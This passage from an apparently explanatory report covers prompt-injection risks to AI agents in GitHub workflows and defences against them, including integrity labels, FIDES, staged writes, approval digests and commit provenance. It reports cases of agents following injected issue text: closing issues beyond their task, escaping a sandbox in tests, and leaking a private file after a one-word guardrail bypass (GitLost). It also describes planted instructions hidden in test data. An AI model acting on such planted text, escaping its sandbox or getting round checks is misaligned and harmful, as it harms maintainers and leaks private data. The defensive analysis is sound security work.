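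| Case | How an outsider's input took effect | What led to the high-trust job | Was an agent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | An agent with a command line followed an issue title (inferred) | The shared cache, then a nightly token that was valid for releases | Yes, to get in by the inferred route |
| Codex labeler | An agent followed an issue and escaped its sandbox (in Depi's tests) | Tokens in the runner's memory, then the cache (not shown in full) | Yes, to get in |
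| elementary-data | A script inserted a comment into a command | A tag that started the release workflow | No |
| npm package in StepSecurity's list | A comment started the publishing workflow | Nothing further, since that job could already publish | No |
| Radware's campaign | Commands in issues, pull requests and comments | Not established | No |

In the first two rows, the agent only provided initial access. The later steps, from the cache to the publishing token, would have worked equally well for an attacker who got in through a faulty script. Khan makes the same point when he writes that the components of the attack on Cline were not new.

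Even so, agents make it much easier for attackers to find a way in. A script that mishandles text contains a specific mistake, which a scanner can often detect and a maintainer can fix permanently. Cline's workflow had no such mistake. It deliberately gave the agent a stranger's issue to read and a command line to use. Developers usually fix command injection by passing the text as plain data, but an agent that has to interpret the text can still follow instructions in it.

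Cline's post-mortem concludes that giving a command line to an agent that reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This is a useful assumption when checking a pipeline, even though a well-trained model will refuse many attacks. The date library's maintainers already treat its test job this way because it runs strangers' code. They can treat the issue agent the same way and trace what it could reach: the cache it can write to, the machine it runs on and any workflow its actions can start. If the agent only needs to read an issue and choose a label, they can also remove its command line.

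## Ranking the text an agent reads by its source

A run started by a trusted person can still follow a stranger's instructions. The date library's issue agent closed issues 40 to 60 this way, and the same can happen when a timer starts the agent. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated a more serious version in *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025). An attacker files an issue with an open-source project, a maintainer assigns it to Copilot, and Copilot adds a back door to the software.

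Rules about who may start a run can't close this gap, because the person who starts the run isn't the person who wrote the text the agent reads. A project can also give each piece of text an integrity level, which ranks how far to trust it based on who wrote it and who has vetted it. A program outside the model can then use that level to limit what the agent may read, or what it may do afterwards. Jha and colleagues found that most defences for coding agents rely on a model's judgement. A rule based on integrity levels gives the same result however persuasive the text is.

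### Integrity labels before AI agents

Ranking data by trustworthiness is older than language models. Military computers in the 1970s ranked documents by secrecy and kept secrets away from people without clearance. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) applied similar ranks to trustworthiness. Under its strict policy, a program may not read data below its own integrity level or write to data above it. This prevents low-integrity data from reaching a high-integrity file, even through a program that isn't malicious.

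Biba also described a looser policy, the low-water mark. A program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and it can no longer write to anything higher. The strict policy would hide the stranger's issue from the issue agent, while the low-water mark would let the agent read it but then prevent it from closing other issues. Under either policy, the agent could not have closed issues 40 to 60.

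In Biba's scheme, one authority sets the levels for everybody. Myers and Liskov removed that requirement in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997), which deals mainly with secrecy. In their model, each owner attaches a policy to their own data and can relax it without asking anyone else. This suits software projects, where a company's billing team may decide who sees its code while the maintainers of a public library decide whose issues to trust.

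Relaxing a secrecy policy is called declassification. The counterpart for integrity is endorsement, in which a trusted party deliberately raises the integrity level of some content. A maintainer who reads a stranger's issue and marks it as safe for an agent has endorsed it.

### The read and write rules

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, states the decentralized rules as comparisons between sets of tags. Every agent, item and destination has a set of secrecy tags, S, and a set of integrity tags, I. Secrecy tags record which confidential sources the data came from, and integrity tags record how trustworthy the data is.

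```
Read:    S(item) ⊆ S(agent)           I(item) ⊇ I(agent)
Write:   S(agent) ⊆ S(destination)    I(agent) ⊇ I(destination)
```

An agent may read an item if the agent has clearance for every confidential source behind the item and the item is at least as trustworthy as the agent requires. The agent may write to a destination if the destination has clearance for every secret the agent may hold and the agent is at least as trustworthy as the destination requires.

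These sets can represent a ranked scale if each item carries the tags for its own level and every level below it. Suppose the levels are "unapproved" and "approved", and an agent requires both tags. The agent may read a member's comment, which carries both, but not a stranger's issue, which carries neither. For secrecy, suppose an agent carries the tag `private:acme/billing` because it has clearance for that private repository. It can't write a public comment, because the comment has no secrecy tags.

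The program that compares the sets doesn't have to interpret the tags. A separate component, which GitHub Next calls a guard, assigns the tags for each source of data. This makes it easy to add a new source, but even a correct comparison won't catch a guard's mistake.

### How FIDES tracks labels while an agent works

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language models in a Microsoft system called FIDES. In its basic form, FIDES labels every piece of text as either trusted or untrusted. The agent's context, meaning everything the model has received so far, counts as untrusted as soon as any part of it is. Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks the context's label and allows calls with real consequences, such as payments, only if the context is trusted.

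This is Biba's low-water-mark policy. Its drawback is that once an agent has read one email from a stranger, it can't do anything important for the rest of the task.

FIDES avoids this partly by hiding text from the model. When a tool returns something less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If a user asks the agent to forward her three newest emails to a colleague, the model can request this without reading them. The user decides to send the emails and chooses the recipient, and only the contents come from strangers. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message.

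Keeping untrusted text in a variable that the main agent never reads doesn't work if the agent's next step depends on what the text says. Instead, a second model with no tools reads the variable and answers in a format that the main agent has fixed in advance. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. A project can decide that an answer this short has no room for an instruction and let the agent act on it, which endorses the answer but not the text.

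For the date library, the second model could read a new issue and answer with one of four labels, "bug", "question", "feature" or "duplicate", which carries two bits of information. A hostile issue could still get the wrong label. But an instruction to close issues 40 to 60 wouldn't fit in the answer, so the agent that can close issues would never receive it.

FIDES handles secrecy with lists of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Chen may read one file, and Ben, Chen and Dana may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Chen. FIDES blocks the agent from sending it to a chat group that includes Ana. This guarantee covers only direct flows of data. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secret text that led to those calls.

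### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace chat (Slack) settings. They paired every task with every attack in the same setting and counted the successful attacks. They also counted the tasks each agent completed when there was no attack. The figures below are for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

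| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The zeros need some qualification. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels already matched the attacks. A real project has to guess where hostile text will appear. The researchers also reviewed the benchmark's results by hand and discounted some attacks that it had scored as successes. Some had clearly been scored wrongly, because the checks had blocked the harmful call. Others had changed the wording of the agent's output but not its actions, and a project that publishes an agent's summaries might reasonably count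 those as harm.

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks, while FIDES with checks completed 50%. The paper emphasises that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, or 16 points more with the reasoning model o1. This is good evidence that hiding text in variables works better than blocking the agent. But the drop from 84% to 50% is more relevant to a team deciding whether to adopt labels at all.

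Current models would probably lose less performance, since GPT-4o and o1 are now far behind the frontier. GPT-4o often confused the variables' names, and switching to o1 raised FIDES's score in the travel setting from 41% to 68%. Better models can't eliminate the loss, though, because some tasks require what the rule forbids. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

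Sorting issues is a task of this kind because the right label depends on what the stranger wrote. The second model, with its fixed list of answers, seems well suited to it. However, Costa and colleagues left fixed formats out of the version of FIDES they tested because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the results don't measure the part the date library would need most.

### Integrity filtering in GitHub Agentic Workflows

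GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a project describe an agent's job in a plain-language file, which GitHub's tools turn into an ordinary workflow. When the feature entered public preview in June 2026, GitHub (2026) listed integrity filtering among its safeguards. The filter removes text below a chosen integrity level before the model receives it, rather than letting the agent read everything and then restricting it. This is close to Biba's strict policy.

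A gateway, a program that sits between the agent and GitHub's data, does the filtering. When the agent requests a list of issues, the gateway works out each issue's level, drops any below the workflow's minimum and passes on the rest. It logs every removal with the author's name and the reason, so maintainers can check whether it is filtering out anything useful.

GitHub's reference page defines five levels:

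| Level | What gets it |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators; pull requests in public repositories that don't come from a fork; recognised bots; everything in a private repository |
| unapproved | Content from past contributors and first-time contributors |
| none | Everything else, including content from people with no association |
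| blocked | Content from accounts on the project's block list |

A workflow can set any of the first four levels as its minimum, but blocked content never gets through. Merging counts as the strongest endorsement, so the leap-year fix rises to the top level when a maintainer merges it, even though its author is an outsider.

GitHub Next argues that ranking text by its source is more dependable than searching it for suspicious phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction or spread it over several fields, but doing so doesn't make them members of the project.

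According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), a release on March 17 set the default minimum level to "approved" for public repositories and "none" for private and internal ones. The looser default makes sense if a company trusts everyone it lets into a private repository. But a support tool may copy customers' emails into private issues, where an agent would read strangers' text unfiltered. Raising the minimum to "approved" wouldn't help, because GitHub gives that level to everything in a private repository. The company would have to mark the copied issues with a label that lowers their level.

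### The order of overrides

Maintainers can override the level that an item would get from its author. GitHub's reference page applies the first of these rules that matches:

1. If the author is on the block list, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, such as "needs-security-review", its level becomes "none".
3. If the author is on the project's list of trusted users, the level rises to at least "approved".
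4. If the item has an approval label, such as "human-reviewed", the level rises to at least "approved".
5. Otherwise, the item keeps its original level.

GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* formally requires this order and lists tests for it. One test checks that an issue with both an approval label and a refusal label ends up at "none".

Unlike the reference page, GitHub Next's account has no refusal labels and includes emoji reactions as a standard override. A thumbs-up from a qualified maintainer raises an item to "approved", a thumbs-down lowers it, and the thumbs-down takes precedence if an item has both. The reference page describes reactions as a feature that a project has to switch on and leaves them out of the order of precedence, so it is unclear what happens to an issue with both a refusal label and a maintainer's thumbs-up. A project that uses both labels and reactions should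 test this case before relying on it. In each document, the block list overrides everything else.

A refusal label such as "do-not-automate" lowers an item only to "none", so an agent whose minimum is "none" can still read it. To hide text from such an agent, the maintainers have to block whoever wrote it.

Setup steps that run before the agent starts send their GitHub requests through a simpler filter, which applies the minimum level but ignores the block list, the trusted users and the labels. If a setup step saves recent comments to a file for the agent, that file could include a blocked user's comment if the comment's original level meets the minimum.

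### Six items under two minimum levels

Suppose the date library runs one agent at the default minimum, "approved", and another at "none". The newcomer has no association with the project, and the maintainers have set up "human-reviewed" as an approval label.

| Item | Level | Visible at "approved" | Visible at "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged commit with the leap-year fix | merged | Yes | Yes |
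| Member's comment | approved | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomer's issue | none | No | Yes |
| The same issue after a maintainer adds "human-reviewed" | approved | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked user's comment | blocked | No | No |
| Dependabot's pull request | approved | Yes | Yes |

The two settings differ only for the newcomer's unreviewed issue. A minimum of "unapproved" would hide that issue as well, and a minimum of "merged" would leave the agent with only the commit.

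### Trusted levels on untrusted text

An item's level depends on who posted it and what vetting it went through, but hostile text can come from a trusted account. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments get the level "approved". Anything a hijacked agent on Ana's laptop posts with her credentials also gets her level of trust. Once somebody notices, an organisation can block the account for all its agent workflows through a shared list. This also hides the account's older comments, but code the account has already merged stays in the files on the runner.

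Bots also post text that other people wrote. Dependabot copies an outside package's release notes into its pull request, so text by that package's authors is ranked as "approved". GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, also includes github-actions among the recognised bots. If the issue agent uses that account to post a comment quoting a stranger's issue, a second agent could receive the quotation as approved content.

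Merged code gets the highest level, but review may not have covered everything in it. A maintainer who merges the leap-year fix has probably checked the arithmetic but may have only skimmed a long file of test data. She could miss a paragraph in that file addressed to AI agents, since it would do nothing when the tests run. A coding agent that later opens the file would read the paragraph as part of the project's own code. If agents will read the repository, reviewers also have to check text that no program executes, which they used to be able to ignore.

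The gateway checks whether an issue has the approval label, but GitHub lets people edit their own issues at any time. A stranger could wait for the label and then rewrite the issue, and the new text would still count as approved unless someone removed the label.

Under the published rule, the label also counts no matter who added it. The date library's issue agent can add labels, so a stranger's text might cause it to add "human-reviewed" to the stranger's own issue. That would expose a more powerful coding agent to text that no person had read. The maintainers should prevent the issue agent from applying any label that counts as an approval. Reactions are better in this respect, because GitHub by default counts only those from accounts at the "approved" level or above.

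### Agents that have to read strangers' text

At the default level, the date library's issue agent would be safe but nearly useless, because it would never receive the newcomers' issues it is supposed to sort.

GitHub's guide recommends "unapproved" for sorting agents and says that an agent at that level receives all incoming content, including content from untrusted users. That conflicts with the reference page, which puts people with no association at the lower level "none". GitHub Next is clearer and presents excluding anonymous first-time accounts as a safety measure. A public software library that did this would lose many good bug reports, since most people who use a library never contribute code to it.

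The protection gained in return is small. GitHub counts someone as a first-time contributor if they are new to this repository but have committed code elsewhere on GitHub, and an attacker can meet that condition in a few minutes.

Having a maintainer approve each issue doesn't solve the problem either. A maintainer who has read an issue carefully enough to approve it already knows whether it is a bug report, and could add the "bug" label herself. Approval is more useful one step later, when an agent is about to write code. Reading an issue takes a minute or two, while fixing the bug may take hours, so a check at that point saves much more work than it takes.

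The date library could therefore use two agents. The sorting agent would run at "none" and could only choose from a short list of labels. The coding agent would run at "approved" and would receive a stranger's issue only after a maintainer had read it. GitHub's reference page advises against applying the output of an agent at "none" without review. This seems too strict for labels, since anyone can correct a wrong one in seconds, but sensible for closing issues. At "none" the filter removes only blocked users' text, so the project's safety depends on limiting what the agent may write.

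The minimum level also applies only to what passes through the gateway, which checks the results of the agent's requests for GitHub data. If a workflow file pasted an issue's title straight into the prompt, as Cline's did, the title would apparently bypass that check.

### GitLost and secrecy

Integrity levels determine whose text reaches an agent. They don't limit where the agent may send what it knows; secrecy tags do that. Noma Security's disclosure of the GitLost vulnerability on July 7, 2026 showed the difference. SiliconANGLE covered it the same day in *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

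According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the vulnerable workflow started when someone assigned an issue in a public repository. The agent read the issue's title and text and replied in a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers hid instructions in an issue, and the agent published the contents of a private file in its reply. GitHub had guardrails against this, but adding the word "Additionally" got past them. An attacker needed no special access and only had to open an issue and wait for it to be assigned.

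It isn't clear how the issue got past the integrity filter, which since March should have hidden a stranger's text by default from an agent in a public repository. The workflow may have set a lower minimum, received the text in its prompt, or predated the default.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blamed the workflow's configuration, while The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported Noma's view that no change to the code could fix the flaw. The configuration was careless. An agent that answers the public doesn't need to read private repositories, and an ordinary job token couldn't have reached them, so somebody must have given the workflow a broader credential.

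Noma's view is right about the model, but code can stop the leak even if the model remains vulnerable to hostile instructions. An agent with clearance for a private repository carries that repository's secrecy tag, and a public comment has no secrecy tags, so under the write rule the gateway would refuse the comment. The gateway wouldn't have to judge the issue's wording, so the word "Additionally" would make no difference.

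GitHub's gateway didn't enforce this rule at first. GitHub Next wrote that the gateway tracked secrecy but didn't control it, so integrity filtering couldn't prevent leaks between repositories. This appears to have changed. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged on July 12, lets a workflow opt out of limits on moving private data to public places, either completely or for named tools, which makes sense only if the limits now apply by default. Strict mode rejects a complete opt-out. The change came five days after Noma's disclosure but doesn't mention it, and it is unconfirmed whether the new limits would stop Noma's exact attack.

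Projects still have a reason to set the scope themselves, because by default an agent may read every repository its token can reach. According to GitHub's documentation for the gateway, when the scope is set to "all", the matching rule for the agent's outputs accepts data with any secrecy tag and so blocks nothing. The date library's maintainers can list their own repository as the only one the agent may read and give the workflow no credential that works elsewhere. A hijacked agent would then have no private code to publish.

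## Separating proposed changes from the power to make them

If an agent has to read strangers' text, the project has to limit what the agent can change. The date library's issue agent only needs to add labels, but the GitHub permission for labels also covers closing issues. With a staged write, the agent doesn't need that permission because it only requests a change, and a separate job checks the request and carries it out.

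Agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows normally make all their changes this way. In *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, Rojas (2026) reports that the feature left preview on October 28, 2026 and works on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans.

### An agent without write access or secrets

GitHub's tools turn each plain-language workflow file into a chain of jobs. In a shortened example from GitHub, an opening job checks who started the run and cleans up the incoming text. Three more jobs follow:

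| Job | What it does | Job token |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reads the repository and requests changes | Can read code |
| Detection | Looks for malicious requests | No permissions |
| Write | Carries out the allowed requests | Can write to one area, such as issues |

A read-only agent could still leak any credential it found on the runner, so GitHub set out to keep all secrets away from agents. The agent runs in its own container behind a firewall that limits which sites it can reach. A proxy in another container holds the language model key and forwards the agent's calls to the model, while the gateway holds the credentials for other tools. Coding agents also need the compilers and other programs installed on the runner, so GitHub lets them read the runner's files but covers selected folders with empty ones.

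The proxy protects the model key from theft but not from misuse. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns projects not to rely on the proxy to distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. A hijacked agent could still spend the project's money on model calls, though Rojas reports a default cap of $10 per run.

An agent that escaped its container, as Codex did in Depi's tests, might reach the credentials of its own job. It wouldn't find the write token there, because GitHub creates that token later, for a different job.

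### How a label reaches an issue

Suppose a newcomer reports that the date library rejects week 53 of 2026. The maintainers' workflow file lets the issue agent do one thing:

```
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    max: 1
```

The label then takes this route:

1. The agent reads the issue and requests the label "bug".
2. A small server next to the agent checks that the request has the right fields and adds it as one line to a file. Nothing has changed on GitHub yet.
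3. The agent's job uploads the file as an artifact and ends.
4. In the detection job, a model with a security-focused prompt reads the file and decides whether the run may continue.
5. The write job checks the request again and adds the label with its own token.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets the order of the checks in the write job. The job checks the request's format and then the number of requests before it cleans the text. If the project has listed permitted websites, the job removes links to any others. It also checks that the request is for a permitted repository, and contacts GitHub only after the request passes every check.

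The instruction to close issues 40 to 60 would fail, because the workflow file doesn't list closing as an allowed action. Even if it did, the agent's 21 requests would exceed the default limit, which GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives as one closed issue per run. The write job would reject all of them instead of carrying out the first. This is sensible, since a batch that far over the limit suggests something has gone wrong.

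A limit per run is weak protection on its own, because a stranger could open 21 issues and ask for one closure in each. The specification's rule about targets helps more, because for actions with a configurable target, the write job must act on the item that started the run unless the maintainers let the agent choose. Under that rule, a run started by one of the stranger's issues could close only that issue.

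The write job's token could still close any issue. But the job runs fixed code that treats the agent's request as data, so persuasive wording in the request has no effect on it. The job has a separate rule for each kind of request, unlike Hardy's compiler, which had no way to distinguish which authority it was using for a given write.

The checks don't verify that "bug" is the right label. A request for the approval label "human-reviewed" would also be correctly formed, so the maintainers need a list of labels that the agent may use. The specification shows such a list for issues that an agent creates. The maintainers can also test the agent first in GitHub's staged mode, in which the write job lists the changes it would have made without making them.

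### How a pull request reaches the repository

A maintainer reads the newcomer's issue and approves it for the coding agent. The agent fixes the bug and commits the change to its own copy of the repository, so nobody else is affected. In the process that GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes, the agent's job then exports the commits as a patch, a text file that lists every changed line. After the detection job examines the patch, the write job fetches the newest version of the main branch, applies the patch on a new branch, pushes that branch and opens a pull request.

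By default the pull request is a draft, which nobody can merge until someone marks it as ready. The agent can't override this setting. The write job also caps a patch at 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes unless the maintainers raise those limits.

By default, the job refuses patches that touch workflow files, dependency lists, security settings or instruction files for agents. A hijacked agent therefore can't loosen the release workflow or leave instructions for the next agent in a file such as AGENTS.md. The rule would also block harmless changes, such as the one-line update to the date library's calendar package, because the version number is in a protected file. For such cases, maintainers can have the job push the branch and open an issue to request a review.

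The main branch may have changed while the agent was working. If the patch applies cleanly to the newer code, the job applies it there, so the pull request can combine the agent's edit with code the agent never saw. If the patch conflicts with the newer code, the job applies it to the older commit and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. These pull requests don't start the project's tests by default, so a maintainer should make sure the tests have run on the combined code before merging.

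### What staged writes leave uncovered

InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. Strict mode, the default, rejects a workflow that gives the agent's own job a write token. A workflow author who turns strict mode off can grant that token, and the agent can then change the repository without any of the checks.

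Custom jobs carry out actions that GitHub hasn't built in. GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs* gives the example of a job that holds a key for Notion, an online note-taking service, and posts the agent's comments there. The safety of such a job depends on its author's code. If the code pastes the agent's text into a shell command, the job has the same flaw that let a stranger take over elementary-data's workflow. According to GitHub, authors can also add to the built-in jobs that run the agent and carry out writes, so a reviewer has to read the whole workflow file, not just the list of allowed actions.

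Some built-in actions are powerful too, such as starting other workflows, approving a pending run and, as an experimental feature, merging a pull request once it meets the project's rules. If the maintainers enabled all of these, an agent's change could reach the main branch without a person seeing it, unless those rules required a review.

The detection job is a useful extra check, but it can be attacked in the same way as the agent. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent and reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so an attacker can try to write instructions that target both models. *Security Architecture* gives no figures for how many attacks the job catches. Projects can add ordinary scanners to the job, and these don't follow instructions in the text they scan.

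Even if every check works, an allowed change can be bad. GitHub's specification lists this as a remaining risk, calling such output "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate". For example, the coding agent could fix week 53 but break week 1 in a small patch that touches no protected file.

### Approval as a grant of authority

According to Rojas, a project that wants a person to judge the change can require a reviewer's approval before any write job runs. Until the reviewer approves, the agent's request is only a proposal. Her approval authorizes that change, which the agent has no authority to do itself. If she approves without reading the change, she may become the confused deputy, using her authority on behalf of the stranger who wrote the issue.

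The record of a maintainer's approval also has to identify what she approved. Suppose the date library's release workflow runs a script called build.py. The maintainer approves the workflow file, and the system stores the file's digest, a short fingerprint computed from its contents that changes whenever they do. Before the release starts, someone edits build.py to add a program to the package. The workflow file's digest still matches, so the check passes and the release includes a program she never approved.

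If a job fetches whatever is on "main" after an approval, it may run code that has changed since the approval. Fetching the exact commit that the GitHub run belongs to avoids this problem. The problem is worse for coding agents on a laptop, because their users often grant standing approvals that let the agent repeat a command for weeks while the files the command uses keep changing.

### Authority-set integrity

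Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, defines what such an approval should cover. The authority set of a task is the set of all repository files that its run is configured to read, including the approved file and everything reached from it. If A is that set and S is the set of files whose contents the approval records, then:

```
Sound:   S ⊇ A     (the approval covers every file the run reads)
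Exact:   S = A     (and it covers no others)
```

A sound approval has authority-set integrity, meaning that a change to any file in the approved set cancels it. If the approval is also exact, it covers only those files, so edits to unrelated files don't cancel it. To compute one digest for the whole set, a program sorts the files by path, pairs each path with the digest of that file's contents, and computes a digest of the resulting list. If a tool loads every file in a folder, the approval record has to cover the folder itself, so that adding a file also changes the digest.

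Hossen searched GitHub for workflows and policy files that depend on other files, and traced those dependencies by hand in 20 public repositories. The authority sets contained 2 to 44 files, with a median of 5. Hossen then checked up to 500 past commits in each repository, 5,251 in total, and found 542 that changed at least one file in the authority set. In 296 of those (54.6%), the approved file did not change.

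| What the approval records | Commits that would cancel it | Relevant changes it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| The authority set | 542 | 0 |
| The whole commit | All 5,251 | 0 |

One repository accounts for 130 of the 296 missed changes, and without it the 54.6% share falls to 43.6%. Hossen also chose cases in which the approved file relies on other files, so the figure doesn't measure how many projects have the problem. It is still good evidence that ordinary development often triggers the problem where it exists, even without an attacker.

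An attacker could use the same gap. Hossen edited local copies of two of the repositories after approval and ran both kinds of check. One edit gave a deployed program permission to write to a storage area. The other changed one line in a settings file, lowering the number of people who must approve a high-risk change from one to zero. The check on the approved file accepted both edits, and the check on the authority set rejected both.

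### Who decides which files count

Computing a digest is easy, but somebody has to list the files. Hossen checked the first 30 lists by hand, changed 12, and gave up on another 7 because they couldn't be completed.

An agent that has just read the repository may still leave out files that an approval should cover. In June 2026, Hossen had OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each do four approval tasks eight times and record the relevant set of files. Of 62 usable records, 61 had a correctly computed digest and 59 covered every file they should have. The 16 runs for one cloud deployment produced five different sets, and two of Claude Code's records left out all 42 files that define what the deployment creates.

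The models have since been surpassed (Codex ran on GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off), and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. The checking program would still be unable to tell a record with missing files from a complete one. Hossen recommends that the program compute the digest itself and get the list of files from somewhere it can check. The deployment tool may log which files it loads, or the project can keep a list in the repository and review changes to it like code. The agent's list can serve as a suggestion.

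Authority sets contain only files in the repository, so they omit the ready-made steps that a workflow runs from other repositories. Workflow lockfiles cover these steps, and GitHub (2026) made them generally available on October 28. A lockfile records the exact commit of each outside step and any steps it uses in turn, and GitHub runs those commits even if the version names later point elsewhere. Administrators can require lockfiles, and Dependabot updates the lockfile in the same pull request as the new version, so a reviewer can see both changes. The packages that a build downloads need a separate lockfile.

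### Authorized transitions

An approval can cover the right files and still be out of date, or meant for a different action. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes rules for deciding whether a project may take a serious step, such as a merge or a release. Under these rules, an approval applies to one exact version, one set of policies and one action, and it expires.

The rules also limit what each piece of evidence can prove:

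what counts = what the evidence claims ∩ what its source is allowed to establish

For a release, the date library might require passing tests and a maintainer's approval. The test program is allowed to confirm only that the tests passed. If its report also included a claim that Ana had approved the release, the system would reject the report. A passing test can't cancel out a failed one for the same requirement, and nobody can relax the requirements during a check.

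A release that passes these checks is eligible for publishing, but the system checks again immediately before publishing it. The version and the policies must not have changed, nobody can have withdrawn the approval, and no earlier release can have already used it. Avirneni's credential broker lacks this last step.

Koch doesn't claim that the system works better in practice. The published code has passed tests on prepared scenarios, but trials in real projects are only planned. The problem that Hossen studied also affects the proposal, which would catch the edit that lowered the number of approvers to zero only if the digest of the policies included the edited settings file.

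### Who may approve

Koch ranks reviewers by how independent they are of the work:

| Class | Requirement | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | None: the same agent, with the same context | The coding agent rereads its patch |
| I1 | A fresh context | The same model reads the patch in a new session |
| I2 | A separate reviewing role, with protected requirements and tests | A review agent with tests that the coding agent can't edit |
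| I3 | An authenticated reviewer who can't change the work, the policies or the criteria | A colleague without write access |
| I4 | A qualified person or team from outside, where the rules demand one | An external auditor |

GitHub's detection job would probably rank as I1, or as I2 if a project adds its own protected checks. Koch states that a second AI doesn't reach I3 just by using a different prompt or model.

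Ana, who requested the fix, is a good judge of whether the agent did what she asked. Her approval is enough for small changes that are easy to undo. But it doesn't protect against her mistakes or against someone who has taken over her account, so a release needs another person's approval. Under a strict reading of I3, even a second maintainer doesn't satisfy it in most projects, because maintainers can usually edit the code they review. A small project can't do much about that, but it can at least refuse approvals from anyone who contributed to the change.

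A model can also determine which requests need a person's approval. GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available in October for Copilot on the command line, in the Copilot app and in Visual Studio Code. Before Copilot runs a command, opens a file path or visits a web address, a language model assesses the request. Requests that it classes as clearly safe go ahead, and the user has to approve the rest. Companies can switch this mode off, or keep it and block the mode that allows every request.

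GitHub's announcement gives no error rates. If the model sends a harmless request to the user, she loses a few seconds, but if it passes a harmful one, nobody reviews it. The announcement also doesn't mention whether the model examines the files behind a command. A command that runs the tests looks safe even when a file that the tests load has changed. Assisted permissions suit a contained machine with no valuable credentials much better than a release job.

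### How carefully people review requests

Asking a person for approval helps only if they read the request. South's warning about approval by reflex and the complaint in GitHub's specification that manual approvals "create bottlenecks" are both plausible, but neither is a measurement. Hossen and Koch didn't test reviewers either, though Koch's list of measures for future trials includes reviewers' time and workload.

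Hossen's counts show how many requests a rule would generate. Suppose a project makes 50 commits a week and an agent has one standing approval. If the approval covers a whole commit, the user has to renew it 50 times a week. If it covers only the authority set, she renews it about five times at the average rate. She would renew it about once a week at the rate for Hossen's policy files and about 24 times at the rate for workflow steps stored in the repository. If the agent had ten standing approvals, these numbers could be several times higher.

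Even a careful reviewer can also approve the wrong change if the request is misleading. Hossen cites a July 2026 report from Wiz about coding agents whose approval prompts showed a file inside the project while a link on the disk redirected the write to a different file. The program that generates the prompt has to follow such links and show the real target, along with the lines that will change.

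The date library's maintainers can keep the number of approval requests low by requiring approval only where a mistake is hard to undo. Adding a label doesn't need approval. A coding agent's pull request already gets a review before someone merges it, so another approval before the job opens the draft would add little. A release already needs a second maintainer's approval, which should name the exact commit. To check whether reviewers are paying attention, the maintainers could occasionally submit a plainly wrong request, with a safeguard that keeps it from taking effect, and see who approves it.

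## Recording which changes an agent wrote

Once a maintainer merges an agent's fix, it looks like any other code in the repository. Suppose the date library's maintainers learn next year that one version of a coding agent often got leap years wrong. To find the changes that version wrote, they would need a record made at the time of each change. Git, which keeps the repository's history, can store this record in several places, but it doesn't check that the record is true.

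### What a commit contains

Ana's agent fixes the week 53 bug on her laptop and commits the change. Shortened, and with invented values, the commit looks like this:

```
parent     7c1e04...
author     Ana <ana@example.com>
committer  Ana <ana@example.com>
signature  (made with Ana's key)

Accept week 53 in long years

Co-authored-by: Coding Agent <agent@example.com>
```

The parent is the previous commit. The author is whoever wrote the code, and Git's documentation describes the committer as "the person who put a piece of code into Git". The two differ when, for example, a maintainer commits a patch that somebody else emailed. The message comes next, and its last line is a trailer, which pairs a label with a value so that programs can read it. Git computes the commit's ID from all of these fields and the files, so changing any part produces a new commit with a new ID.

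Anyone can fill in any of these fields except the signature, and Git's commit command has an option for naming a different author. A stranger could therefore make a commit that names Ana or Copilot as its author.

Ana's software computes the signature from the commit's contents and her private key. GitHub checks it against the public key on her account and marks the commit "Verified" if they match. This proves that someone with access to Ana's key signed exactly these contents, but not that she wrote them. If the agent on her laptop can use the key, GitHub also marks the commits it signs as "Verified" under her name.

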